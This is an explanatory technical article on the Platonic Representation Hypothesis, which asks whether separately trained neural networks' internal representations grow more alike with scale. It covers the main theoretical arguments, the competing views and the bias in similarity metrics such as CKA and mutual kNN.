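# Do AI models come to represent the world more alike as they grow, and what can small models tell us?

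## The claim that models grow more alike with size

Neural networks trained by different teams, with different methods and data, often arrange the same inputs in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that this similarity grows as networks get larger because they are all approaching the same description of the world. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners know the world outside only by the shadows it throws on the wall. In the analogy, the networks are the prisoners and their training data are the shadows. The hypothesis has prompted a great deal of follow-up work, much of it critical. Whether it is right affects how much people can learn about very large AI models by studying small ones.

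### Parameters, layers and representations

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. It consists of a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. Numbers called parameters determine how each layer computes its list. They start out random, and training adjusts them bit by bit to improve the outputs. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, which ranges from hundreds of millions in the small language models common in research to a trillion or more in the largest.

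Given the input "dog", each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, which is the model's representation of "dog" at that layer. The list is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. The number of entries is the layer's width, and the number of layers is the model's depth.

Comparing such vectors directly between two models makes no sense. They can differ in length, and one cannot subtract a vector of 768 numbers from one of 5,120. Equal lengths would not help much, because two runs of the same training method on the same data give different vectors for "cat". Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point this out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* and explain that each run starts from different random values. Only the position of "cat" relative to everything else persists from run to run.

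Researchers therefore compare similarities. They feed a set of inputs to one model and work out, for every pair of inputs, how similar the two vectors are. A thousand inputs give a table of a thousand rows and a thousand columns, whatever the width of the layer. A second model gives a second table of the same size, and the two tables are comparable entry by entry. In the notation of Huh and colleagues, a representation is a function f that assigns a vector to each input, and the table is a *kernel* with entries K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩, the inner product of the two vectors. Alignment is then any score of how similar two kernels are. (In AI safety the same word often means agreement with human values. Here it never does.)

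Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) illustrates the method with names of animals. Suppose two language models process five words: dog, wolf, cat, jellyfish and octopus. Model A places dog and wolf close together, cat slightly farther away on the dog's side, and jellyfish and octopus side by side in a far corner. Model B has the same arrangement, but with cat and wolf swapped. In both models, dog is the nearest neighbour of both cat and wolf, and jellyfish and octopus are nearest to each other. Dog's nearest neighbour is wolf in Model A and cat in Model B, so the models agree on four of the five nearest neighbours.

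The picture also shows why the choice of score matters. Moving the sea animals ten times further from the mammals in model B would change six of the ten pairwise distances without changing any animal's nearest neighbour. This could lower a score based on all the distances but would not affect one based on nearest neighbours.

The same method can compare models that take different kinds of data. A vision model can't process captions, but with a set of captioned pictures, we can build one table by running the vision model on the pictures and another by running the language model on the captions.

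### From matching neurons to the Platonic hypothesis

Researchers were asking whether separately trained networks learn the same things before the hypothesis was proposed. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. All four reached an accuracy between 58.65% and 58.84%. They then paired individual units, the single entries in a layer's list, across networks by how closely their activity correlated over a large set of pictures. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated almost perfectly and the worst at about 0.3. The networks shared a core of features, but each also had some that the others lacked.

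*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) brought size into the discussion by reporting that wider networks arrive at more similar solutions than narrower ones. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) named two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every network has different internal representations, even when all perform equally well. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations.

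They stitched networks together by joining the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another through a single simple trainable layer, then measured how much performance suffered. The error rose by at most about 3% between image networks with different random starts, and by at most about 5% between networks trained with labels and networks trained without them. A weaker network improved when it received lower layers from a network with more data, greater width or longer training. This finding goes beyond similarity, because it suggests that bigger networks learn better versions of the same thing. But the measured similarity already depended on the method. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that compares two whole tables of similarities, ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 between networks trained with and without labels.

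Most of this work concerned vision networks, often trained on the same pictures, and such networks can agree because they have all learned the quirks of one dataset. That explanation is less plausible when a model trained only on text agrees with one trained only on images. Huh and colleagues made this kind of agreement central to their case. They proposed that the representations of neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when the networks differ in training objective, data and modality. A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images or sound. They argue that agreement should grow as models become larger and more general, because fewer good solutions are then open to them.

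### Level, slope and endpoint

The hypothesis combines several claims, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for the rest. Ramidi and Scharp count five:

- representations from different models and modalities have a common structure;
- the common structure is growing;
- it represents the world accurately;
- its accuracy is increasing;
- it captures the fundamental structure of reality.

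They defend only the claim that a common structure exists, and they reject the claim about fundamental reality. They take no position on the other three claims, though they grant that Huh and colleagues have considerable evidence that models grow more alike.

Claims about how model size affects likeness mostly concern three things. The *level* is how alike models are at one size. The *slope* is how much that likeness changes as size increases, and "convergence" here means a positive slope, not just a high level. The *endpoint* is a single representation that all models approach and that, on the Platonic account, mirrors reality.

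In measurements, high similarity between models and a steady rise in similarity do not always occur together. Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, where identical neighbourhoods would score 1. They left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) studied 23 language models from five families (a family is a set of models of several sizes that one developer built to a similar recipe). For 1,456 common words, they compared the directions inside a layer that most promote each word in the model's output. In late layers, agreement between families averaged 0.78 on CKA, but it rose with size only up to about 1 billion parameters and then levelled off. The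 0.16 and the 0.78 come from different scores, so the difference between them means little. Murphy and Brostow present their result as support for the Platonic hypothesis. It supports the claim that models are alike, but for models above 1 billion parameters it is evidence against the claim that they keep growing more alike with size.

The endpoint is harder to determine, but Huh and colleagues derive one candidate for a simplified world of separate events that every modality records without loss. There, certain training methods produce vectors whose inner product for two events a and b equals, up to a constant, log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))]. This is the logarithm of the ratio between how often the two events occur together and how often they would do so by chance. Pictures and text give the same value for each pair of events, so their similarity tables agree.

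Ramidi and Scharp object that much of the shared structure corresponds to nothing in the world. "Dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, and the Portuguese equivalents are also close to each other, although dragons don't exist. This counts against the claim about fundamental reality, but it is a weaker objection to a modest version. Huh and colleagues allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, even one with no physical meaning, so a model of which words and pictures occur together can include dragons.

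Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw the same distinction between a weak reading, on which models approach a common statistical summary of their observations, and a strong one, on which they recover the structure of reality itself. They argue that alignment scores cannot establish the strong reading. An internal state that responds to dogs, and in bad light to horses as well, might represent either, and a table of similarities does not show which. That seems right, but it matters little for forecasts about the insides of future models, which need only the level of alignment and how it changes with model size.

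### What counts as scale

"Scale" has at least four meanings in this literature: the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training, roughly proportional to parameters times data), and capability, or how well the finished model performs. Huh and colleagues list parameters, data and compute when they describe what drives convergence, but the horizontal axis of their main plot shows capability, measured by how well each language model predicts a sample of web text. For vision, they sorted 78 models by performance on a set of benchmark tasks.

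Parameter count, training data and capability usually rise together, but not always. A small model trained on a great deal of text can predict text better than a larger one trained on little, so ranking models by capability can give a different order from ranking them by parameter count. Similarity between models could therefore rise with capability but not with parameter count when the training data are the same. Families such as Pythia, whose developers trained every size on the same text in the same order, come closest to varying the parameter count alone.

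Even parameter count combines width and depth, because larger models tend to have more of both. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that width and depth can each raise a similarity score without any real gain in agreement. Below, "scale" means parameter count unless the text specifies data, compute or capability.

### Why forecasters care

Much of what researchers know about how language models work internally comes from models that are small enough to run cheaply and whose parameters anyone can download. The models that forecasters worry about are larger and often closed to outsiders, and many do not exist yet. If large models converge on similar representations, a finding about the inside of one should hold in the others, up to a change of coordinates.

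There is some direct evidence that findings from one model can apply to another. Murphy and Brostow took the direction that leads from "dog" to "elephant" in a text-only model of 8 billion parameters and rotated it into a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, using a rotation fitted on other words. When they added the rotated direction to the second model's encoding of a dog photograph, the model reported an elephant. Over 24 pairs of objects and four source models, this method worked in 87% of tests, compared with 99% when they used the receiving model's own directions. All of these models have between 2 and 13 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how well findings transfer between models that differ a hundredfold in size.

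Even if large models converge, that alone would not justify drawing conclusions about them from small models. Based on their vision models, Huh and colleagues describe strong models as similar to one another and weak models as each different in its own way. A small model might then be a poor guide to the strong ones, and a discovery about its internals might apply only to that model. The stitching results of Bansal and colleagues are more encouraging, because a weaker network that can use a stronger one's layers presumably holds a rougher version of the same representation. A forecaster therefore needs to measure both how similar large models are to each other and how similar small models are to large ones.

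The AI safety researcher John Wentworth developed a related idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that the world can be summarized compactly, as temperature summarizes the motion of a gas's molecules, and that very different minds and machines will arrive at roughly the same summaries, including human concepts. Similarity between networks is consistent with this hypothesis, but also with the weaker claim that similar learners trained on similar data end up similar.

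### Three current views

Huh and colleagues expect models to keep converging as they grow, across architectures and modalities, towards a common model of reality. Gröger and colleagues hold that networks converge only on "shared local neighborhood relationships", meaning which inputs are represented near each other, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) conclude that the rise in similarity has levelled off for recent language models, and that vision and language models share broad categories but differ in their finer arrangement.

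The evidence does not yet clearly favour any one of these views. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models agree strongly on the overall pattern of distances and less on neighbourhoods, which fits poorly with the Aristotelian view. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the conflict to differences in how strict the tests are. They also argue that the correction for chance that Gröger and colleagues used, which removed the global trend, can itself make a trend disappear when applied to the best-matching pair of layers. They regard global convergence as an open question.

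## Why larger models might represent things more alike

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why alignment should grow with scale, all based on how training works. Training searches the functions that a network of a given design and size can compute (its *function class*) for one that scores well on the training data. Many functions may score about equally well, and training then tends to find a simple one, either because the designers penalise large parameter values or because the search method tends to produce simple functions even without such a penalty. The capacity argument concerns the size of the function class, the multitask argument the data and tasks, and the simplicity argument the choice among functions that score equally well.

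### Capacity, tasks and simplicity

The capacity argument assumes that one representation is best for the training objective. A small network cannot compute it exactly, and two small networks of different design will differ from it in different ways. Larger networks can come closer to it, which also brings them closer to each other, since two networks within a distance ε of the best representation are within 2ε of one another. The argument also requires plenty of data and a training method good enough to find that representation. If the networks have different objectives, the same representation must be best for all of them. Adding parameters enlarges the set of functions a network can compute, so this argument applies directly to parameter count.

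This argument's weak step is to assume a single best representation. Even if one function is best, different representations can produce it equally well, because training scores only the network's outputs, not its hidden layers. In a network whose layers are plain matrices, one can multiply a layer's vectors by any invertible matrix and have the next layer undo the multiplication. The outputs and the score stay the same, but the network's table of similarities can change greatly.

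In the multitask argument, each task rules out some representations. Any representation that works for ten tasks also works for the first five, so the set of workable representations can only shrink as tasks accumulate. Huh and colleagues treat text prediction as many tasks in one. Continuing a recipe, for example, takes different knowledge from continuing a proof. A small and a large model trained on the same text face the same tasks, so the argument applies to model size only to the extent that the larger model learns to do more of them.

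However, a set can shrink without its members becoming more alike. The places within a metre of the North or South Pole make up a tiny part of the Earth's surface, yet two of them can be 20,000 kilometres apart. The trick of multiplying a layer by a matrix and undoing it in the next layer also works for any number of tasks.

Huh and colleagues raise the concern that a network with a billion parameters could detect dogs in a needlessly complicated way. They answer with the simplicity argument: deep networks tend to find simple fits, this tendency strengthens with size, and there are fewer simple fits than complicated ones. Like the capacity argument, this one is about parameter count. Its doubtful premise is that the tendency strengthens with size, and does so fast enough to outweigh the much larger number of complicated solutions a bigger network can reach. "Simple" can also be read in several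 ways, such as small parameter values, little activity in the hidden layers or insensitivity to noise, and these can favour different representations.

### A candidate for the common endpoint

Even if all three arguments hold, they leave open what the shared representation would be. For their idealised world of separate events, Huh and colleagues derive the candidate mentioned above, which is called pointwise mutual information (PMI). The derivation applies to *contrastive* learners, which train by telling two kinds of pairs apart. A positive pair consists of two observations that occurred close together, so the pair (a, b) turns up with its joint probability P(a,b). A negative pair consists of two independent draws, so it turns up with probability P(a)P(b). Suppose that a share p of all training pairs are positive. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given pair is positive are

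p P(a,b) / [(1 − p) P(a)P(b)].

The learner scores each pair by the inner product of its two vectors, and it does best when that score equals the logarithm of these odds:

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] + log [p / (1 − p)].

The first term is the PMI of a and b, which is positive for pairs that occur together more often than chance would predict and negative for pairs that do so less often. The second term is the same for every pair, so a perfectly trained learner's similarity table is the table of PMI values plus a constant.

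Suppose a world has four equally likely events, which are patches of red, orange, blue and green. If neighbouring patches were independent, any particular pair would have probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Suppose instead that a patch and its neighbour are both red with probability 0.15, red and orange with probability 0.05, red and blue with probability 0.025, and red and green with probability 0.025. The other colours follow the same pattern, with blue and green appearing together as often as red and orange.

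| Pair | Joint probability | Ratio to chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, red | 0.15 | 2.4 | 0.88 |
| orange, orange | 0.15 | 2.4 | 0.88 |
| red, orange | 0.05 | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| red, blue | 0.025 | 0.4 | −0.92 |

A model trained on pixels and a model trained on colour words arrive at the same table if each colour has its own word, because renaming events does not change how often they occur together. If the language instead has a single word, "warm", for both red and orange, that word has probability 0.5 and occurs next to itself with probability 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.40, compared with 0.25 by chance. Its PMI with itself is log 1.6, or 0.47. This value replaces both the 0.88 for each colour with itself and the −0.22 for red with orange, so no language model of any size can recover the difference between red and orange from the text. The PMI between "warm" and "blue" is still −0.92.

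Real colours behave roughly like this. Huh and colleagues computed PMI from 300,000 pairs of nearby pixels in small photographs, and separately measured the distances between 20 colour words in two language models. Both gave approximately the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

The derivation has limits even within its idealised world. The entries in a table of inner products must add up to at least zero, because their total is the squared length of the vectors' sum. The sixteen PMI values for the four colours add up to −4.72, so no set of vectors can reproduce them without adding a constant of at least 0.295 to each value. In the version above, where the constant is log [p / (1 − p)], this means at least 57% of pairs must be positive. Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant exists if the world is smooth enough. An exact match also needs enough dimensions. Three are enough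 for four colours, but a model with a few thousand dimensions can't exactly reproduce an arbitrary table for millions of sentences.

### Contextures: which part of the table a model keeps

*Contextures* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of what a model keeps when it has too few dimensions. The theory covers training methods that pair an input X with a *context variable* A. Zhai (2025) lists examples in a doctoral thesis with the same title. For an image classifier, A is the label; for a model that fills in missing words, it is the text with some words blanked out; and for CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, it is the caption.

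The pairing defines an operator T, which turns any function g of the context into a function of the input by averaging:

(Tg)(x) = E[g(A) | X = x].

T works like a very large matrix. It has singular functions, each with a strength between 0 and 1 that measures how well the context predicts that feature of the input. The singular functions of the input are also the eigenfunctions of the operator that applies the transpose of T and then T. Zhai and colleagues prove that, for a range of common objectives, a d-dimensional representation is optimal when it spans the top d of these functions, excluding the constant function, which carries no information. Some objectives reweight the functions first.

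In the colour world, X is a patch and A is its neighbour. The strongest function, at 0.6, separates warm colours from cool ones. The next two, tied at 0.4, separate red from orange and blue from green. A one-dimensional representation would record only whether a colour is warm or cool, while a three-dimensional one would record everything.

On this account, large networks align because the set of functions they can compute grows until it includes the top functions. This adds a specific target to the capacity argument. The target depends on the pairing that designers chose, so two models with different contexts can have different targets. The theory also determines only the *span* of a representation, meaning everything one can compute from it by weighted sums, and two networks with the same span can still have different similarity tables.

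If a wider layer means a larger d, a wide model would keep what a narrow one has and add finer distinctions, because the top 1,000 functions include the top 100. That would make it easier to learn about large models from small ones.

Zhai and colleagues tested the effect of size on a small dataset about abalone, a shellfish. They computed the top 128 functions exactly, trained networks of many widths and depths on the same context, and compared each network with the exact solution, averaging over 15 runs. At well-chosen sizes, the networks shared more than 80% of their ten nearest neighbours with the exact solution. Agreement rose with width and depth at first, then stalled or fell. With three hidden layers, it peaked at a width of 512. Zhai and colleagues suspect that the larger networks were harder to train in the same number of steps, because a wider network can compute everything a narrower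 one can. If so, with longer training, agreement would still level off as networks grew, but it would not fall.

### How much freedom training leaves

Two models can behave identically and still differ inside. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* when its behaviour determines its internals, up to some specified change. A language model scores each possible next token v (a word or piece of a word) in a context c by an inner product ⟨h(c), w_v⟩, where h(c) is its final representation of the context and w_v is a vector for the token, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Training minimises the *cross-entropy*, a penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. Multiplying every h(c) by an invertible matrix G, and every w_v by the inverse of G's transpose, leaves all the scores unchanged.

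*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proved that two models with the same predictions differ by at most an invertible linear map, provided that they have the same width and the data are varied enough to exercise every dimension. *All or None* (2024) relaxes both conditions. The 2020 result resembles an exact version of the multitask argument. Each token acts as a task with its own readout w_v, and once the readouts cover all the dimensions, only a linear map remains free, however many more tokens are added.

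Such a map can still greatly change a similarity score. Suppose a model places three inputs at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The nearest neighbour of the first input is the second. If we stretch the first axis by a factor of three, the second input moves to (3, 0), and the third becomes the nearest. A language model with the stretched vectors could make exactly the same predictions if its token vectors shrank by the same factor along that axis.

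Actual language models have less freedom than this, because they normalise a layer's vectors to a standard length before using them. Murphy and Brostow show that only a rotation, possibly with uniform rescaling, can pass through this step without changing what the network computes. A model's function therefore fixes the angles between its vectors. Two separately trained models could still have different angles, but when Murphy and Brostow carried directions for words from one language model into another, a rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map. Normalisation alone does not seem to be the reason, since replacing it in a small vision model did not make rotations any worse relative to general linear maps. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the models agree because they learned from the same world, but they have not tested this.

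Other objectives leave less freedom to begin with. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) learn to give similar vectors to paired inputs, while an extra term stops all the vectors from collapsing into one point. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove that JEPAs trained separately on different modalities can reach the same representation up to a rotation, which doesn't change the similarity table. They assume that the world has finitely many states, that each picture or sentence identifies exactly one state, and that training pairs link any two states as often in one modality as in another. Training on each modality is then the same optimisation problem in different coordinates, so the solutions agree if the problem has only one solution up to rotation.

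For a standard kind of JEPA, the training problem has only one solution if there is a gap in strength between the last function that the representation keeps and the first that it drops. In the colour world, a one-dimensional JEPA meets this condition because the function it keeps has strength 0.6 and the first it drops has strength 0.4. A two-dimensional JEPA doesn't meet it, because the second dimension could separate red from orange, blue from green, or some of each. Two training runs could therefore end up with different representations.

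The gap requirement can fail even for the pairs Balestriero and LeCun describe as ideal, which are two observations of one scene, such as two captions of the same photograph. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, points out that if every observation determines the state, both members of such a pair show the same state. Red then pairs only with red, all the strengths equal 1, and there is no gap. With 60 states and 8 dimensions, the optimal solutions form a space of 436 dimensions, of which rotations account for only 28, and two optimal networks can differ as much as any two representations can. The theorem still holds for pairs that link different but related states, provided there is a gap, but it doesn't cover the accompanying experiments because a caption describes only part of a photograph, as Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge.

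Those experiments do show that the choice of pairs matters. The two researchers trained the same small text network on the same captions in three ways, and compared each version with a separately trained image network. The text and image networks shared 6.2% of their ten nearest neighbours when the pairs were different captions of one image, 4.7% when they were fragments of a single caption, and 4.2% with next-token prediction. Chance would give 1%. The ranking fits their explanation that next-token prediction pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, so the model also learns the author's wording and style, which have no counterpart in a picture.

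With more data, the effect outweighed parameter count. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters, trained on texts that accompany 940 million web images, scored 0.184 for alignment with the vision model DINOv2, while the language model Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters scored 0.154. The comparison favours the JEPA somewhat, because many of its training texts were descriptions another model had written from the images. But on identical texts, next-token prediction needed 42 times as many training samples to reach the same alignment as the JEPA. Balestriero and LeCun suggest that language models align with vision through scale because they need very dense data to connect different descriptions of one scene. That would make training data the important part of scale, though they offer this explanation as a heuristic, not a theorem.

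### Objections and replies

#### Different modalities carry different information

Huh and colleagues raise this objection themselves. A picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description of a total solar eclipse leaves out much of what it is like to watch one. The derivation of PMI required every modality to record events without loss, and the colour example shows what happens when that condition fails. They reply with a weaker hypothesis, that alignment rises only to a limit set by the information the two inputs share and by each model's capacity. As a preliminary test, they had a language model condense detailed image descriptions to various lengths. The representations of longer descriptions matched those of the pictures better.

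Under this reply, there is still a limit to how alike vision and language models can become. That limit matters much less for two language models trained on similar text, since they receive nearly the same information.

#### Spare capacity permits many equally good solutions

Large networks have more parameters than a task needs, so networks that do the same task could represent it differently. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every optimal solution for networks made of two matrices and showed that the same outputs are compatible with almost arbitrary hidden representations. As an illustration, they chose a perfect solution to a classification task in which the hidden vectors, plotted as dots, form the shape of an elephant.

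They also found that, among all the optimal solutions, those with the smallest weights share a single similarity table, which the training data determine completely. The same is true of those with the smallest hidden activity and output weights. Robustness to noise in the parameters also forces a network to adopt a representation that reflects its task, but robustness to noise in the inputs and low error on new data do not. Two of these networks can therefore generalise equally well and still have unrelated representations, which casts some doubt on the idea that capability itself produces alignment.

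Noise in training may lead networks to represent things more alike. The noise arises because stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training networks, estimates each step from a small random sample of the data. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) analyses chains of trainable matrices placed between fixed ones. Almost all optimal solutions are misaligned, but the noise favours solutions with small gradients, and those are all aligned. Every layer of one network then matches every layer of another up to rotation and scale, even if the networks differ in width and depth and receive differently transformed versions of the same inputs.

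Ziyin and Chuang stress that the arguments from capacity, tasks and simplicity don't explain this result. The aligned and misaligned solutions compute the same function, and once a network is wide enough for the task, making it bigger changes nothing. They also list six ways to break the alignment. Two are common in practice: training data with features available to only one network, and weight decay, which penalises large parameters.

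Weight decay, which favors small weights, is an example of why the meaning of "simple" matters. In the two-matrix networks of Braun and colleagues, the solution with the smallest weights has a similarity table that depends on the inputs as well as the task. Two networks trained on the same inputs would therefore agree, but Ziyin and Chuang show that two networks with different views of the data would not. If something similar holds in realistic models, a preference for small weights would make language models more like one another but not more like vision models.

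#### The same behaviour can have a disorderly inside

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) doubt that scaling leads to good representations. They compare two tiny networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended evolution with no fixed target picture. The other learned to copy the finished picture by gradient descent. Because each network draws only one picture, the activity of every unit can also be shown as a picture, and these pictures look radically different between the two networks.

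In the network trained by gradient descent, information about a single concept is split across disconnected pieces, and features that should be independent interfere with one another. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation* and hypothesise that large models have such representations too.

The skulls show that two networks can behave the same way while representing things differently. They are weaker evidence against convergence, because the two networks came from entirely different procedures. Networks trained by gradient descent could all be fractured in much the same way, and so align with each other without approaching an ideal description of the world. The experiment also used single images and very small networks, so it can't show whether fracture gets better or worse with size.

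#### Reinforcement learning may add variation between runs

The theories above mostly describe training on a fixed body of data. Developers now usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This can amplify chance differences between models. If a model happens to try one approach early and is rewarded for it, it tries that approach more often, so its training data differs from that of a model that started with another approach. An OpenAI employee has said that rerunning this stage with only the random seed changed gives a model a slightly different personality. Reinforcement learning can also make up a large share of training. xAI said in 2025 that its model Grok 4 had used as much compute in reinforcement learning as in pretraining on text.

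On the other hand, models with different personalities may still arrange ordinary words and pictures in similar ways. Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained network and may change its representations only a little. It can also give models shared tasks, such as solving the same mathematics problems or passing the same software tests, which by the multitask argument should make their representations more alike. No theorem comparable to those for fixed data settles how reinforcement learning affects the similarity between models. Finding out would require measuring the same models before and after reinforcement learning, over several seeds.

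### The curve each argument predicts

The arguments lead to different expectations about what happens when developers increase the parameter count and keep the data and training method the same.

| Argument | More parameters, same data | What else would change alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Rise to a ceiling | Better optimisation; objectives with the same best solution |
| Multitask | No rise, unless larger models master more tasks | Steady rise with more data and tasks |
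| Simplicity | Steady rise, if the preference for simple fits keeps growing | Explicit penalties on complexity |
| Contextures | Rise to a ceiling, perhaps followed by a fall | More similar contexts |
| Noise in training | No rise once the network is wide enough | Weight decay and differing data lower it |
| Pairing of observations | No rise predicted | Better pairs, or much more data |
| Spare capacity without further constraints | No rise | Small weights or robustness to parameter noise raise it |

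The fractured representation hypothesis does not predict how alignment changes with model size, because it concerns the quality of representations, not how similar they are between models. Whatever trend the other arguments predict, differences in information between modalities limit how closely models trained on different modalities can align. Reinforcement learning could make larger models less alike than those arguments predict if developers use a growing share of compute for it as models get larger.

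So the case for a steady rise from parameters alone depends on the simplicity argument, whose key premise is also the least secure. The capacity and contexture arguments are better supported, but they predict that the rise will stop, and neither gives the size at which this happens in a language model. Measurements suggest that whether larger models represent things more alike may depend on what one compares. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that vision and language models converge robustly on which inputs are related, but that the trend is much flatter for the exact distances between inputs.

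Larger models are usually trained on more data, so a steady rise in similarity across released models is compatible with the multitask argument even if parameter count contributes nothing. Families such as Pythia help separate the effects of data and parameter count, but they can't easily show whether similarity keeps rising with size or levels off. The two curves look the same until similarity starts to level off, which may happen only in models larger than any in the family.

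## How alignment is measured, and how model size distorts the score

Researchers use several measures of alignment. Some give higher scores to larger models even when the two models have nothing in common, so a score that rises with model size may reflect the measure rather than greater alignment.

### Four scores for one pair of models

Suppose two models each represent a word by a single number, its position on a line. Model A puts violin at 0, cello at 1, flute at 3, hammer at 8, saw at 9 and drill at 12. Model B puts violin, cello and drill at the same positions as Model A, but flute at 5, hammer at 7 and saw at 8.

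Mutual kNN finds each word's k nearest neighbours in each of two models and counts how many appear in both lists. The example below uses k = 2.

| Word | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| violin | cello, flute | cello, flute | 2 |
| cello | violin, flute | violin, flute | 2 |
| flute | cello, violin | hammer, saw | 0 |
| hammer | saw, drill | saw, flute | 1 |
| saw | hammer, drill | hammer, flute | 1 |
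| drill | saw, hammer | saw, hammer | 2 |

The models share 8 of 12 neighbours, which gives a score of 0.67. In general, if N_A(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of input i in model A, the score over n inputs is

(1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

The other three scores use every pair of inputs. Let X be a table with one row per input and one column per entry of model A's vectors, and let Y be the same for model B, with each column's average subtracted in both. Linear CKA is

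‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The same number comes out if we read each model's table of similarities, XXᵀ or YYᵀ, as one long list and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, ranks all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of inputs by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating or reflecting one model's points to fit the other's as closely as possible:

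d = min ‖X − YQ‖, over all rotations and reflections Q.

Gröger and colleagues turn the distance d into a similarity score, 1 − d/‖Y‖. This version needs vectors of equal width. For models of different widths, Murphy and Brostow fit the rotation only between the directions they can match across the two models.

| Score | Value in the example | What leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual kNN, k = 2 | 0.67 | Rotation, uniform rescaling, and any change to the distances that keeps every input's k neighbours |
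| Linear CKA | 0.95 | Rotation and uniform rescaling |
| RSA | 0.90 | Rotation, uniform rescaling, and any distortion that keeps the pairs in the same order of distance |
| Procrustes | 0.76 | Rotation and reflection |

The models differ mainly in where they place "flute". This reduces the number of neighbours they share by a third but hardly affects the broad split between instruments and tools, which mostly determines the CKA score.

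Stretching the vectors along one axis can change all four scores, so two models with identical predictions can score below 1. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) avoids this problem because its score doesn't change under any invertible linear map, but that invariance may be too broad. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) recount in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that earlier scores failed to match corresponding layers of networks that differed only in their random starting values, whereas CKA succeeded.

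Two models can agree closely on which points are neighbours but barely agree on the broad layout, or the reverse. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* illustrates this with 20 points in five clusters. If a second model keeps each cluster intact but moves the clusters around, RSA restricted to the three nearest neighbours is 1.00 and ordinary RSA is 0.14. If the clusters stay in place but the points within each one trade positions, ordinary RSA is 0.93 and RSA restricted to the single nearest neighbour is −0.16.

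### Wider layers agree more by chance

If we shuffle the captions in a set of pictures so that every picture has the wrong one, a good similarity score should fall to about zero. Ordinary CKA often stays well above zero because it adds up small chance similarities.

CKA's numerator is, up to a constant that cancels, the sum of the squared covariances between each entry of one model's vectors and each entry of the other's. For unrelated models and unlimited inputs, all these covariances would be zero. With n inputs, each is slightly off by chance. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the expected square of each covariance is 1/(n − 1). Layers of width d_x and d_y have d_x d_y of them, so the expected total is

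d_x d_y / (n − 1).

When the layers are narrow compared with n, the denominator grows only like √(d_x d_y), so the chance score is roughly √(d_x d_y) / (n − 1). For wider layers, Murphy and colleagues give an approximation that simplifies to d / (d + n + 1) when both layers have width d. The table applies it to 1,024 inputs, the number Huh and colleagues used to compare vision and language models.

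| Width of both layers | Chance CKA | Chance mutual kNN, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.0098 |
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.0098 |
| 2,048 | 0.67 | 0.0098 |
| 5,120 | 0.83 | 0.0098 |

In a random layer of width d, a vector's inner product with itself is about d, while its inner product with another vector is only around √d. In wide layers, both similarity tables therefore have large values on the diagonal and relatively small values elsewhere, which makes them look alike whatever the inputs were.

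Wider layers also inflate the score when models really are related. Suppose half the variance in each of two representations comes from a shared signal and half from independent noise. With unlimited inputs, CKA would be 0.25. Gröger and colleagues prove that with a fixed number of inputs, the measured score approaches 1 as the layers get wider.

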